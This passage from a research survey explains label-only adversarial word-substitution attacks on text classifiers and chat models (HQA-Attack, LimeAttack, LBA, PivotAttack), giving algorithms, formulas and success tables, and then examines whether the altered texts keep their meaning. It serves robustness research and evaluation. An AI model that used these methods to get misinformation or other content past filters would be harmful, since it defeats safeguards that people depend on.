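3. Exchange the remaining replacements for closer synonyms, again as long as the answer stays wrong.

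In an invented example, the review is "The plot drags but the lead actor is truly wonderful." Random replacement gives "The storyline hauls but the lead performer is honestly prodigious", which the victim model labels negative. The attacker restores "plot", "drags" and "actor" in turn, and the label stays negative. Restoring either "truly" or "wonderful" makes it positive again, so those two replacements stay. Finally, the attacker replaces "prodigious" with "marvellous", which is closer to the original and keeps the label negative. The result is "The plot drags but the lead actor is honestly marvellous."

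This works without scores because the search takes place near the victim model's decision boundary, where restoring a single word often changes the label, so the label alone is informative.

The random start also determines whether the attack succeeds, since the later steps only improve a text that already fools the victim model. Attacks that share a starting method therefore have identical success rates, so researchers compare them by how many words they change and how much meaning they keep.

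### From a genetic algorithm to HQA-Attack

*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to a 2021 attack by Rishabh Maheshwary and colleagues, which it calls the first label-only attack on text. After the random start, the 2021 attack runs a genetic algorithm that favours the altered texts most similar to the original. This search takes many queries.

TextHoaxer (2022), by Muchao Ye and colleagues, works with word vectors instead. It represents all the replacements as a single matrix of shifts, one for each word, and estimates how to adjust the matrix. Its objective rewards similarity to the original text and penalises shifts that are large or affect many words. LeapAttack (2022), also led by Ye, alternates between real words and continuous vectors. It moves the text towards the point where the label changes, estimates a direction there from random samples, and looks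 for real words that lie in that direction.

In the second step, HQA-Attack recalculates after each restoration how much restoring each remaining word would increase similarity. The earlier attacks calculate these gains once per round, then go through the words in order of gain, even though each restoration changes the text and therefore the remaining gains. Recalculating requires no queries, because the attacker runs the similarity model.

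For each word that is still changed, HQA-Attack then looks for a closer synonym without trying all 50 candidates. It tries five at random and keeps the one that gives the most similar text while still fooling the victim. Let v̄ be the vector of this word and s̄ the similarity of the text that contains it. The attack next samples five synonyms of this word, with vectors vⱼ, calculates the similarity sⱼ that each would give, and combines them into a direction:

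u = Σ αⱼ(vⱼ − v̄), where αⱼ = (sⱼ − s̄) / Σ|sₗ − s̄|

Each synonym shifts u towards itself if it would raise the similarity and away if it would lower it. Among the original word's synonyms that still fool the victim model, HQA-Attack picks the one whose direction from v̄ is closest to u.

The table shows the share of words that each attack changed against BERT with a limit of 1,000 queries:

| Attack | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
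|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (Maheshwary) | 14.5% | 17.8% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| LeapAttack | 14.6% | 16.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1% | 11.0% | 6.8% | 3.6% |

LeapAttack is newer than TextHoaxer but beats it only on IMDB. HQA-Attack's lead is clear on everything except MR.

Most of the improvement over the random start comes from restoring original words. Against a convolutional network, the random start changed 38.6% of the words in Yelp reviews, or about 59 words per review. A version of HQA-Attack that restored words but chose the remaining synonyms at random reduced this to 7.9%, and the full attack reduced it to 6.3%. Without restoration, the attack changed 19.3% of the words.

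Liu and colleagues also attacked the commercial text services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, using 100 film-review sentences and at most 350 queries each. HQA-Attack changed 7.1% of the words on Google Cloud and 6.2% on Alibaba Cloud. TextHoaxer changed nearly the same percentages, but its texts were less similar to the originals.

### Estimating importance from random maskings

LimeAttack starts from the original text, as TextFooler does, and recovers a word ranking from labels alone. Masking one word hardly ever changes the label, but masking many at once sometimes does. LimeAttack therefore masks random words in a number of versions of the text and applies LIME, the method that Fazla and colleagues also tried for ranking words, to the victim's labels instead of its scores. The linear model is

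g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is masked, and θᵢ is used as the word's importance score. Suppose the victim model answers "negative" for seven of the nine versions that hide "wonderful", but for only one of the eleven that show it. "Wonderful" then gets a large θ, although no query tested that word alone. The weights in the fit are intended to favour versions close to the original text.

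LimeAttack sends one masked version of the text per word, so the number of queries at this stage grows with the text's length, as it does when ranking words by deletion. Yahoo questions average 151 words, so their masked versions would exceed the 100 queries that Zhu and colleagues usually allow. The attack presumably uses fewer masked versions for these questions.

LimeAttack then replaces words from most to least important, using a beam search that keeps up to ten texts. Without scores, it can't tell which texts are closest to changing the label. Choosing by similarity to the original is a poor substitute, because a very similar text may also be far from fooling the victim. LimeAttack therefore fills a third of the places with the most similar texts, a third with the least similar and a third with random ones. With 1,000 queries on MR, this succeeded against BERT on 39.3% of sentences.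 Keeping only the most similar texts gave 35.8%, and keeping only the least similar gave 31.5%. Replacing words in random order gave 30.1%.

With 100 queries, LimeAttack had a small advantage over attacks that begin with random replacements. It succeeded on 29.2% of MR sentences, compared with 27.0% for TextHoaxer, and on 37.4% of Yahoo questions, compared with 36.3% for the genetic algorithm.

### LBA: sampling instead of greedy search

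LBA keeps the random start but replaces the greedy search that follows, which Guo and colleagues argue can miss good combinations of replacements. They borrow from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which draws samples from distributions too complicated to sample directly. The method proposes a small random change to the current sample and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how the new sample compares with the old one.

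In LBA, the samples are altered texts. After the random start, it repeats three steps until the queries run out:

1. **Proposal.** It picks a random position from those that the starting text changed and inserts a random synonym. It may pick the same position again later.
2. **Acceptance.** It calculates an acceptance value α for the new text and draws a random number between 0 and a constant β. If the number is below α, it accepts the text. A rejected text costs no query.
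3. **Query.** It sends the accepted text to the victim. If the answer is wrong, LBA restores any original words it can and updates its best result.

For a current text x\* and a proposed text x′, the acceptance value is

α = min(1, [π(x′) / π(x\*)] × [g(x\* | x′) / g(x′ | x\*)])

The target function π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x) estimates how good an adversarial example the text x′ would make. A estimates the chance of fooling the victim model, and Q measures quality.

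LBA computes A from the attack's own history. It counts how often each position was among those changed when the victim model gave a wrong answer, then applies a softmax to the counts. This replaces TextFooler's word ranking and improves as the attack goes on. But because the softmax uses raw counts, a position with three more successes than another gets e³, or about 20, times its weight, so early luck may matter a lot.

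Q is a weighted sum:

Q = 0.25 × S + 0.50 × C + 0.15 × G + 0.10 × P

S is the semantic similarity to the original, and C measures how far the modification rate has fallen since the random start. G is 1 if the new text has no more grammatical errors than the current one and 0 otherwise, and P depends on perplexity.

For example, if β = 1, the two texts have equal quality, and the proposed change is at a position with two fewer successes than the last one, then α is e⁻² ≈ 0.14, ignoring g. LBA would therefore discard about six in seven such proposals without a query.

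Two of the printed formulas look reversed. P rises with perplexity, so it would reward awkward writing. The factor g is supposed to steer the search towards similar texts, but its ratio as printed equals e raised to S(x\*) − S(x′), which slightly favours the less similar text. Neither reversal should matter much, since P has the smallest weight and similarity changes little from one step to the next.

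Guo and colleagues used the same query limits as in their TextFooler runs, and counted the random start's queries towards those limits. The table gives the smallest and largest limits for attacks on BERT. All five label-only attacks have the same success rate because they use the same random start. "Best older attack" is whichever of the genetic algorithm, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack changed the fewest words.

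| Test set | Queries | Success, all five | Words changed, best older attack | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 25.4% | 14.3% |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 14.9% | 12.7% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 8.8% | 3.7% |

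LBA's advantage is largest on the longer reviews and with few queries. The older attacks catch up as the query limit rises, while LBA improves only a little. On MR with 50 queries, LBA changed 16.6% of the words when its target function used only the quality term and 19.6% when it used only the history, so both parts contribute.

These success rates are far above TextFooler's under the same limits, even though TextFooler uses the model's scores. At the lowest setting, TextFooler's rates were 14% on MR and 32% on Yelp. The random start can change a third of the text at once, while TextFooler uses its first queries to rank words and rejects any replacement that lowers the similarity too far. The higher rates therefore don't mean that attacking with only labels is easier.

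Guo and colleagues also attacked three chat models, with 50 queries per MR sentence and 200 per Yelp review. They omitted the genetic algorithm from these attacks.

| Victim | Test set | Success, all four | Words changed, best older attack | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) | MR | about 90% | 21.0% | 14.9% |
| LLaMA 2 | Yelp | about 63% | 27.9% | 12.9% |
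| Vicuna (7 billion) | MR | over 90% | 14.8% | 11.4% |
| Vicuna | Yelp | about 75% | 23.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | MR | about 72% | 31.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | Yelp | about 51% | 31.4% | 22.3% |

BERT was easier to fool on the longer reviews than on single sentences, but all three chat models were harder to fool on them. GPT-4o changed its answer on about half of the reviews, and LBA's texts for it had about 34 changed words each. After that many changes, it is less clear that the original label still applies. (It is also unclear which model this was. The paper calls it GPT-4o but gives the version name of a text-to-speech model based on the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

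### PivotAttack: finding the words that hold the answer in place

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text, as LimeAttack does, but look for groups of words that matter together. They define a pivot set as a small group of words that keeps the victim's answer stable. As long as the pivot words stay visible, masking other words at random rarely changes the answer. For a set S, the measure is

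p(S) = the probability that f(z) = f(x)

where f is the victim, x is the original text and z is a randomly masked version that keeps every word in S. PivotAttack looks for the smallest set with p(S) of at least 0.85.

The attack first masks words at random in five versions of the text. If the model's answer is too stable across these versions, the attack treats the text as not worth attacking. Otherwise it builds a pivot set one word at a time. For "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the best single word is "great", but it doesn't reach the threshold alone. Adding "character" reaches it, so the pivot set is "great" and "character".

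The attack estimates each p(S) from queries, so it needs a way to choose which candidates to query more. Liang and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query to a masked version that keeps the set is one pull. The KL-LUCB algorithm calculates a confidence interval for each candidate. It then uses the next queries on the candidate above the threshold that looks weakest and the one below it that looks strongest, since those are the hardest to tell apart.

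The algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set's p(S) is within ε of the best possible value. Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, so the guarantee is only that p(S) has at least a 15% chance of being no more than 0.9 below the best value. Since p(S) is a probability between 0 and 1, this guarantees almost nothing, and the method has to be judged by its results.

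The search for pivot words may use up to 80% of the queries. The rest go towards replacing pivot words with near neighbours from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses. The attack chooses replacements that keep the text similar to the original. If queries remain after the pivot words, it moves on to the other words, using the estimates it already has.

These are the success rates against BERT with 100 queries:

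| Attack | SST-2 | MR | Amazon | Yelp | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 8 | 18 | 79 | 133 | 151 |
| PivotAttack | 30.6% | 47.5% | 15.5% | 9.7% | 39.7% |
| LimeAttack | 27.2% | 40.1% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 36.6% |
| HyGloadAttack | 25.0% | 41.3% | 16.3% | 9.7% | 36.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 18.7% | 37.0% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 29.6% |

HyGloadAttack, a 2024 attack that begins with random replacements, ties with PivotAttack on Yelp and beats it on Amazon reviews, although Liang and colleagues say that PivotAttack consistently outperforms the other attacks. Against a recurrent network, choosing the pivot words at random instead of searching for them lowered PivotAttack's success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR.

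The bandit search becomes harder as texts get longer. A 133-word review has 133 candidates for the first pivot word, but the search is limited to 80 queries, so it can't test every candidate unless it reuses the same masked version for several of them. Across three sets of film and customer reviews, the success rate falls as the reviews get longer, from 47.5% on MR to 9.7% on Yelp.

### Why one paper reports 97% and the other 10%

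Against BERT, LBA succeeds on 97% of Yelp reviews with 200 queries, and PivotAttack succeeds on 9.7% with 100. Neither the quality of the attack nor the extra queries is the main reason for this gap. Both papers also tested the genetic algorithm, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack on this task. These three attacks also reached 97% in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but only about 6% in Liang and colleagues'.

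The main difference is what counts as a success. Guo and colleagues state no limit on the number of changed words. Their 97% is the share of reviews for which random replacement found some text that fooled BERT within 200 queries, so it measures the starting step that LBA shares with other attacks rather than LBA in particular.

PivotAttack skips any text whose modification rate exceeds

h = min(h_max, 10% + B/L)

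where B is the number of queries left, L is the number of words in the text and h_max is a fixed ceiling. The limit therefore starts loose and tightens towards 10% as the queries run out. Liang and colleagues don't spell out the limit for the other attacks, but there clearly was one, because they excluded the shortest SST-2 sentences as impossible to attack within it. They also follow much of LimeAttack's setup, and LimeAttack counts a success only if less than 10% of the words change. The modification rates fit this explanation too: TextHoaxer changed 3.4% of the words in Liang and colleagues' Yelp successes and 17.2% in Guo and colleagues'.

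Such a query limit is especially restrictive for attacks that begin with random replacements. If those replacements change 38.6% of a 133-word review, as they did in HQA-Attack's test on a convolutional network, the attack has to reduce the number of changed words from about 51 to 13. Restoring those 38 words takes at least 38 queries, even if the label stays wrong after each one is restored. PivotAttack avoids this by starting from the original text, but it has no adversarial example to fall back on if the search fails.

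Results on Yahoo questions help to separate the effect of the limit from that of the query budget. They come from Zhu and colleagues and from the HQA-Attack paper, and cover the genetic algorithm, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack against BERT:

| Limit on changed words | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|
| under 10% | 100 | 33% to 36% |
| under 10% | 1,000 | 62% to 63% |
| none stated | 1,000 | about 99% |

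Both matter. Ten times as many queries nearly doubled the success rate, and dropping the limit took it almost to 100%.

The two Yelp figures therefore measure different things. PivotAttack's successful attacks changed 1.0% of the words, or one or two per review, while LBA's changed 8.2%, or about twelve. An attacker with 100 queries rarely fools BERT by changing one or two words, but changing about a dozen almost always works. Neither paper tested the other's attack, so it is unclear which would do better under the same rules.

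### Do larger models resist better?

BODEGA offers the most systematic comparison of model sizes, though seven of its eight attacks have access to the victim's scores. The eighth, SCPN, paraphrases the whole text and uses about eleven queries. The table gives the BODEGA score of the best attack on each victim, so a lower number means a more robust model. The first number in each cell is for making correctly flagged, non-credible texts pass as credible, and the second is for any change of label.

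| Task | Recurrent network | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Rumours | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.39 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.21 |
| News | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.45 |

The recurrent network, by far the smallest model, is the most vulnerable on every task. Among the other three, size doesn't predict robustness. Przybyła and colleagues emphasise that attacks on the larger Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT, and suggest that smaller models may be the better choice where people try to evade a filter. The 27% comes from fact-checking, where attacks scored 0.52 against the larger Gemma and 0.41 against BERT. On news articles, the longest texts, the larger Gemma was clearly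 the most robust of the four. If any change of label counts as a success for the attacker, it was also more robust than BERT on propaganda and about as robust on rumours. BERT and Gemma also differ in how they were trained, since Przybyła and colleagues adjusted all of BERT's weights but trained only a small number of added weights for Gemma.

Experiments with smaller models show no clear pattern either. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) tests BERT-Attack on short film reviews against BERT and four models from 2019. The attack fooled BERT, DistilBERT and XLNet every time, ALBERT 90% of the time and RoBERTa 80%, with an average of 85 to 135 queries. DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers but was fooled no more often. The paper doesn't report how many texts were attacked, though, and every success rate is a multiple of ten,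 so the sample may have been as small as ten.

A model's accuracy on the original texts is a better guide to how well it resists attack than its size is. Zhu and colleagues tested LimeAttack against five models on 100 MR sentences, without first training the models for the task. The attack succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and had classified 82% of the sentences correctly before the attack. It succeeded 28% of the time against a version of T5 with 780 million parameters and 93% accuracy, and 25% of the time against ChatGPT, which had 92% accuracy.

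PivotAttack's results are similar. "Untrained" here means that the model received only an instruction, and "trained" that it also learned from labelled examples.

| Victim | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: attack success | MR: accuracy | MR: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1 billion), untrained | 81.7% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), untrained | 89.0% | 16.1% | 79.7% | 44.1% |
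| BERT, trained | 96.5% | 9.7% | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| DistilBERT, trained | 96.3% | 8.6% | 97.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), trained | 98.3% | 3.9% | 97.0% | 32.1% |

The two Qwen rows are the fairest comparison because the model is the same size in both. Training it for the task reduced the attack's success on Yelp from 16.1% to 3.9%. On MR, the trained Qwen was hardly more robust than the much smaller DistilBERT, which was about equally accurate. An inaccurate model's predictions may already be close to changing on many texts.

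PivotAttack's most striking result was against the untrained Qwen, where it succeeded on 93.5% of Yahoo questions. But that model had sorted only 23.7% of the questions into the right one of ten topics, and changing the few answers that such a weak classifier gets right reveals little about language models in general.

All of these victim models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. BERT and its relatives date from 2018 and 2019, GPT-3 from 2020, and LLaMA 2 and Vicuna from 2023. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are newer, but Liang and colleagues used versions with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The strongest chat model in these experiments is the one Guo and colleagues label GPT-4o. It was also the hardest of their victim models to fool, but their attacks still changed its answer on about half of the Yelp reviews.

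## Whether the changed text still means the same

If an attack changes 34 words of a review, the victim model has made a mistake only if readers would still give the review its original label. An attack may try hundreds of versions of each text, too many for readers to judge during the search, so it uses automatic checks to test whether each version is close enough to the original. Published success rates usually count every misclassified version that passes these checks.

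### What the automatic checks miss

TextFooler and many later attacks reject a change if a sentence encoder gives the original and changed texts too low a similarity score. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng et al., 2021) lists thresholds of 0.936 for BAE, 0.878 for TextFooler and only 0.2 for BERT-Attack. PWWS has no such check.

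Even a fairly high similarity threshold can let through a change that reverses the meaning. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) put other words in the positions TextFooler had changed in AG News items. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. When they put random common words in up to ten positions, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, even though the items average only 39 words. Encoders of this kind seem to respond mainly to how many words two texts share.

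When Jin and colleagues ran a regression on their TextFooler classification results, the modification rate explained 94% of the variation in the similarity score. They concluded that both are good measures of how much a text has changed. But a similarity score that can be predicted so well from the modification rate adds little information to it.

Word vectors are better at excluding antonyms, because the vectors TextFooler uses were built to keep antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee measured how well the cosine between two word vectors separates correct synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for synonyms of the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it was 0.43, so a stricter threshold tends to remove correct synonyms before wrong word forms.

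PWWS often replaces a word with a synonym for the wrong sense of that word. In "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend" for the intended sense of "recommend" and "urge" for a different one, and PWWS treats both as synonyms. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in AG News items and found that 20% matched the sense of the original word, while 75% belonged to another sense. These shares are approximate because they used an automatic tool to identify each word's sense, and such tools make mistakes.

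A part-of-speech filter keeps nouns as nouns and verbs as verbs, but does nothing else to preserve meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", even though every replacement has the same part of speech as the original word.

Grammar checkers catch some of the errors that attacks introduce. LanguageTool, a free rule-based checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". Errors of that type appeared 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the altered texts. But LanguageTool also misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per news item into the wrong form, it reported only 0.97 errors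 per item.

Perplexity penalises clumsy writing but not a change of meaning. It also averages over all the words, so one bad word raises it less in a longer text. Suppose a replacement lowers the probability of one word from 0.1 to 0.0001 and leaves the other words' probabilities unchanged. The perplexity of a 20-word sentence then rises by 41%, but that of a 200-word review rises by only 3.5%.

### What readers think of the changes

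The first human tests of TextFooler suggested that it mostly preserved meaning. Jin and colleagues had two judges per task compare 100 altered texts with the originals, scoring "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. For film-review sentences, the average score was 0.91, and the judges' labels for the altered and original sentences agreed 92% of the time.

Morris and colleagues argue that asking about similarity is too lenient, because people call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. They instead asked crowd workers to rate whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The workers saw the two texts side by side with the differences highlighted. For each attack and test set, ten people rated each of 100 successful examples. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic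 algorithm 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers considered necessary.

Workers also saw a mix of altered and original sentences and judged which ones a computer had changed. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals. This test used only single sentences from MR, because judging long texts this way takes too much time.

The team then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between the word vectors and 0.98 between the two texts, using a different sentence encoder, and it rejects any change that adds an error according to LanguageTool. They chose the two thresholds from further human ratings. This table compares the versions against BERT:

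| Test set | Average words | Meaning rating, original version | Meaning rating, strict version | Success, original version | Success, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Yelp | 152 | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | 215 | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |

Most of the original successes therefore depended on loose checks. A better search hardly helps once the checks are strict. On MR, the genetic algorithm raised the success rate from 10.6% to 12.0% of the sentences, but it also raised the number of queries from 27 to 4,432. The word-vector threshold made the most difference. Removing it brought the success rate on IMDB back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% when the sentence threshold was removed and 15.0% when the grammar check was removed.

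Researchers have criticised the thresholds both for what they let through and for what they reject. Chiang and Lee found that the strict version often just changes a word's form. Such changes score high on word-vector similarity, and LanguageTool frequently misses them. Hauser and colleagues object that such high thresholds also reject many replacements that readers would accept. They found that readers were more likely to accept a replacement when either similarity score was higher, but no single cut-off separates good replacements from bad ones.

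### Judging each replacement separately

Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers about individual replacements, since readers who compare two whole texts may not bother to look closely at a few changed words. The workers rated 100 replacements from each attack with some of the surrounding text, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating and the share rated above 5, which stands for "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved:

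| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Although BAE had the strictest similarity threshold of the four attacks, it got the worst ratings. So the encoder evidently doesn't remove words that fit the sentence but change its meaning.

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all the replacements in a text are acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the probability that an attack changes exactly i words, then

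P(all acceptable) ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

A one-word TextFooler attack has a 24% chance of being fully acceptable (q = 0.24), a two-word attack 5.8% and a three-word attack 1.4%. Averaged over the attacks, the estimated chance of being fully acceptable is about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

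This formula assumes that replacements in a text are independent. The researchers think this makes their estimate too generous, because readers are less tolerant of several changes than of one. But the quality of the replacements probably varies between texts, which has the opposite effect. If 24% of the texts had only good replacements and the rest had only bad ones, 24% of the attacks would be acceptable, no matter how many words they changed.

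The standard is also hard to meet in a long text. Even if readers accepted 95% of the replacements, an attack with 13 changes, about the average for TextFooler on IMDB, would pass only 51% of the time, and one with 104 changes, as on the fake-news articles, would pass 0.5% of the time. Hauser and colleagues tested only AG News items and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, so these figures for longer texts are extrapolated.

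### Whether readers would still give the same label

The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), asked 378 people to label the texts themselves. The texts were film and customer reviews of at most 50 words, both originals and versions altered by nine attacks that had fooled DistilBERT. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. They also suspected a computer had changed 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals.

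The attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |

Random guessing between the two labels would be right half the time, so BAE's and CLARE's texts often no longer expressed the original opinion. TextFooler's result did not differ significantly from that of the original texts. The study's other three attacks, which all replace words with synonyms, did about as well as TextFooler.

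In one study, about 4% of TextFooler's attacks were acceptable, while in another, 86% of its texts were still labelled correctly. The results differ mostly because the studies asked different questions. A review can contain a badly chosen word and still be obviously positive. Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked how well the altered text preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, and TextFooler averaged only 2.47.

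The result that matters depends on the attacker's purpose. If readers still give the original label, the victim model has made a mistake, even if no one would write the text that way. Someone who wants to get a false story past a filter also needs readers to understand it and not be suspicious. Readers were suspicious of 87% of the altered texts they found least clear, but only 26% of those they found clearest.

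Changing more words made the texts less clear and more suspicious, but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues selected texts evenly across modification rates of up to 40%, so heavily altered texts are probably overrepresented, and the overall rate of suspicion may be higher than it would be for typical attacks.

Przybyła and colleagues report that automatic scores also agreed poorly with human judgement in a 2024 competition on attacking misinformation classifiers. According to the CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, at least two people judged each pair of texts, and a third joined if they disagreed. The texts came from the fact-checking task, so they too were short.

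### Keeping the label but losing the reader

More recently, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the texts that LBA, their label-only attack, had produced against BERT with the smallest query limits. They asked GPT-4o to classify each text and to indicate whether it could fully understand it.

| Test set | Words changed | Correct label, original texts | Correct label, altered texts | Altered texts fully understood |
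|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.0% | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG News | 14.3% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 8.2% | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 4.2% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

On AG News, GPT-4o classified nearly as many altered items correctly as originals, but fully understood fewer than one in six of the altered ones. A reader can tell from a few surviving words that a text is about sport without being able to follow what happened. In MR, by contrast, changing one word in a short sentence can remove the only opinion it contains.

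GPT-4o fully understood more than twice as large a share of LBA's texts on MR as on AG News. Sentence similarity doesn't reflect this difference, since it averaged 0.85 on both datasets.

GPT-4o's answers may not show whether an attack changed a text's meaning. Guo and colleagues don't report how many unaltered texts GPT-4o fully understood, and news summaries full of names and abbreviations may be hard to follow even before any changes. GPT-4o is also vulnerable to this kind of attack, so when it gives the wrong label, the altered text may have misled it without changing what the text means to people.

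A small human test suggests that this second problem doesn't explain the MR result. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of altered versions of 50 MR sentences and 50 IMDB reviews, produced by attacks with somewhat larger query limits. They were correct on 70.4% of the MR sentences and 90.6% of the IMDB reviews, close to GPT-4o's 66.2% and 91.9%.

### What changes with length

Automatic similarity scores make attacks on longer texts look better at preserving meaning. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.65 for TextFooler's MR sentences and 0.86 for its IMDB reviews. But crowd workers in a study by Morris and colleagues, who rated whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, gave the two test sets almost the same scores, 3.37 and 3.41. The similarity score is higher for IMDB because TextFooler changes a smaller share of the words, but the changes are apparently no better.

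Guo and colleagues' volunteers found that a long review is more likely to keep its original label after an attack. This is because a long review usually expresses its opinion more than once, so if the attack garbles one sentence, the reader can still tell from the others whether the writer liked the film. The same applies to other texts only if they repeat their main point, which long texts don't always do.

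The BODEGA study by Przybyła and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether the changed text keeps its meaning. For each of the four tasks, they hand-labelled the 20 successful BERT-Attack attacks on the recurrent network with the highest BODEGA scores. One of the labels, "local", means that the damage was limited to a few sentences that weren't crucial, so it applies only to the two tasks with longer texts.

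| Effect of the changes | News articles | Propaganda sentences | Fact-checking | Rumour threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Typographic change | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammatical change | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change in meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Local damage | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change in meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The attacks preserved the overall message in 19 of the 20 news articles, but substantially changed the meaning of 8 of the 20 rumour threads, which are also long. Przybyła and colleagues explain that replies in a Twitter thread often drift away from the topic instead of repeating the first post, so changing one or two words can change what the whole thread is about. These examples were the highest-scoring attacks against the weakest victim model, so a random sample would probably preserve meaning less often.

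Local damage can still be serious. In one news article, BERT-Attack changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in a sentence reporting which part of the city the Syrian army had retaken. The article has the same political slant as before, so its correct label in a hyperpartisan news task stays the same. But the sentence now reports a different event, and its conclusion that the whole city is under government control no longer follows, because the east was the last part that opposition forces held.

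In a fact-checking task, a change of this size would invalidate the attack. One attack on such a task changed a film's release year in a claim from 1986 to 1987. This made a true claim false, so the victim model was right to change its answer.

### How an average hides a ruined sentence

BODEGA's semantic score averages the BLEURT scores of matched sentences. The program matches each sentence with the one closest to it by edit distance. (For fact-checking, it only separates the claim from the evidence.)

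Suppose an attack ruins one sentence of a 30-sentence article, so that it scores 0.3, and leaves the other 29 unchanged with a score of 1. The average is

(29 × 1 + 0.3) / 30 = 0.977

The same damage gives an average of 0.86 in a five-sentence paragraph and 0.993 in a 100-sentence report. An attacker who had to keep the average at 0.95 or higher could ruin two sentences in the 30-sentence article and seven in the 100-sentence report. One of them could be the sentence that states the main point.

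A low average also doesn't show how the damage is spread across a text. BERT-Attack's successful attacks on news articles had an average semantic score of 0.63, even though its character score was 0.97. In a 30-sentence article, 16 ruined sentences would produce roughly that average, but so would slight damage to every sentence. The two cases need separate judgements, because a reader might recover the message from 14 intact sentences but not from 30 awkward ones, or the reverse.

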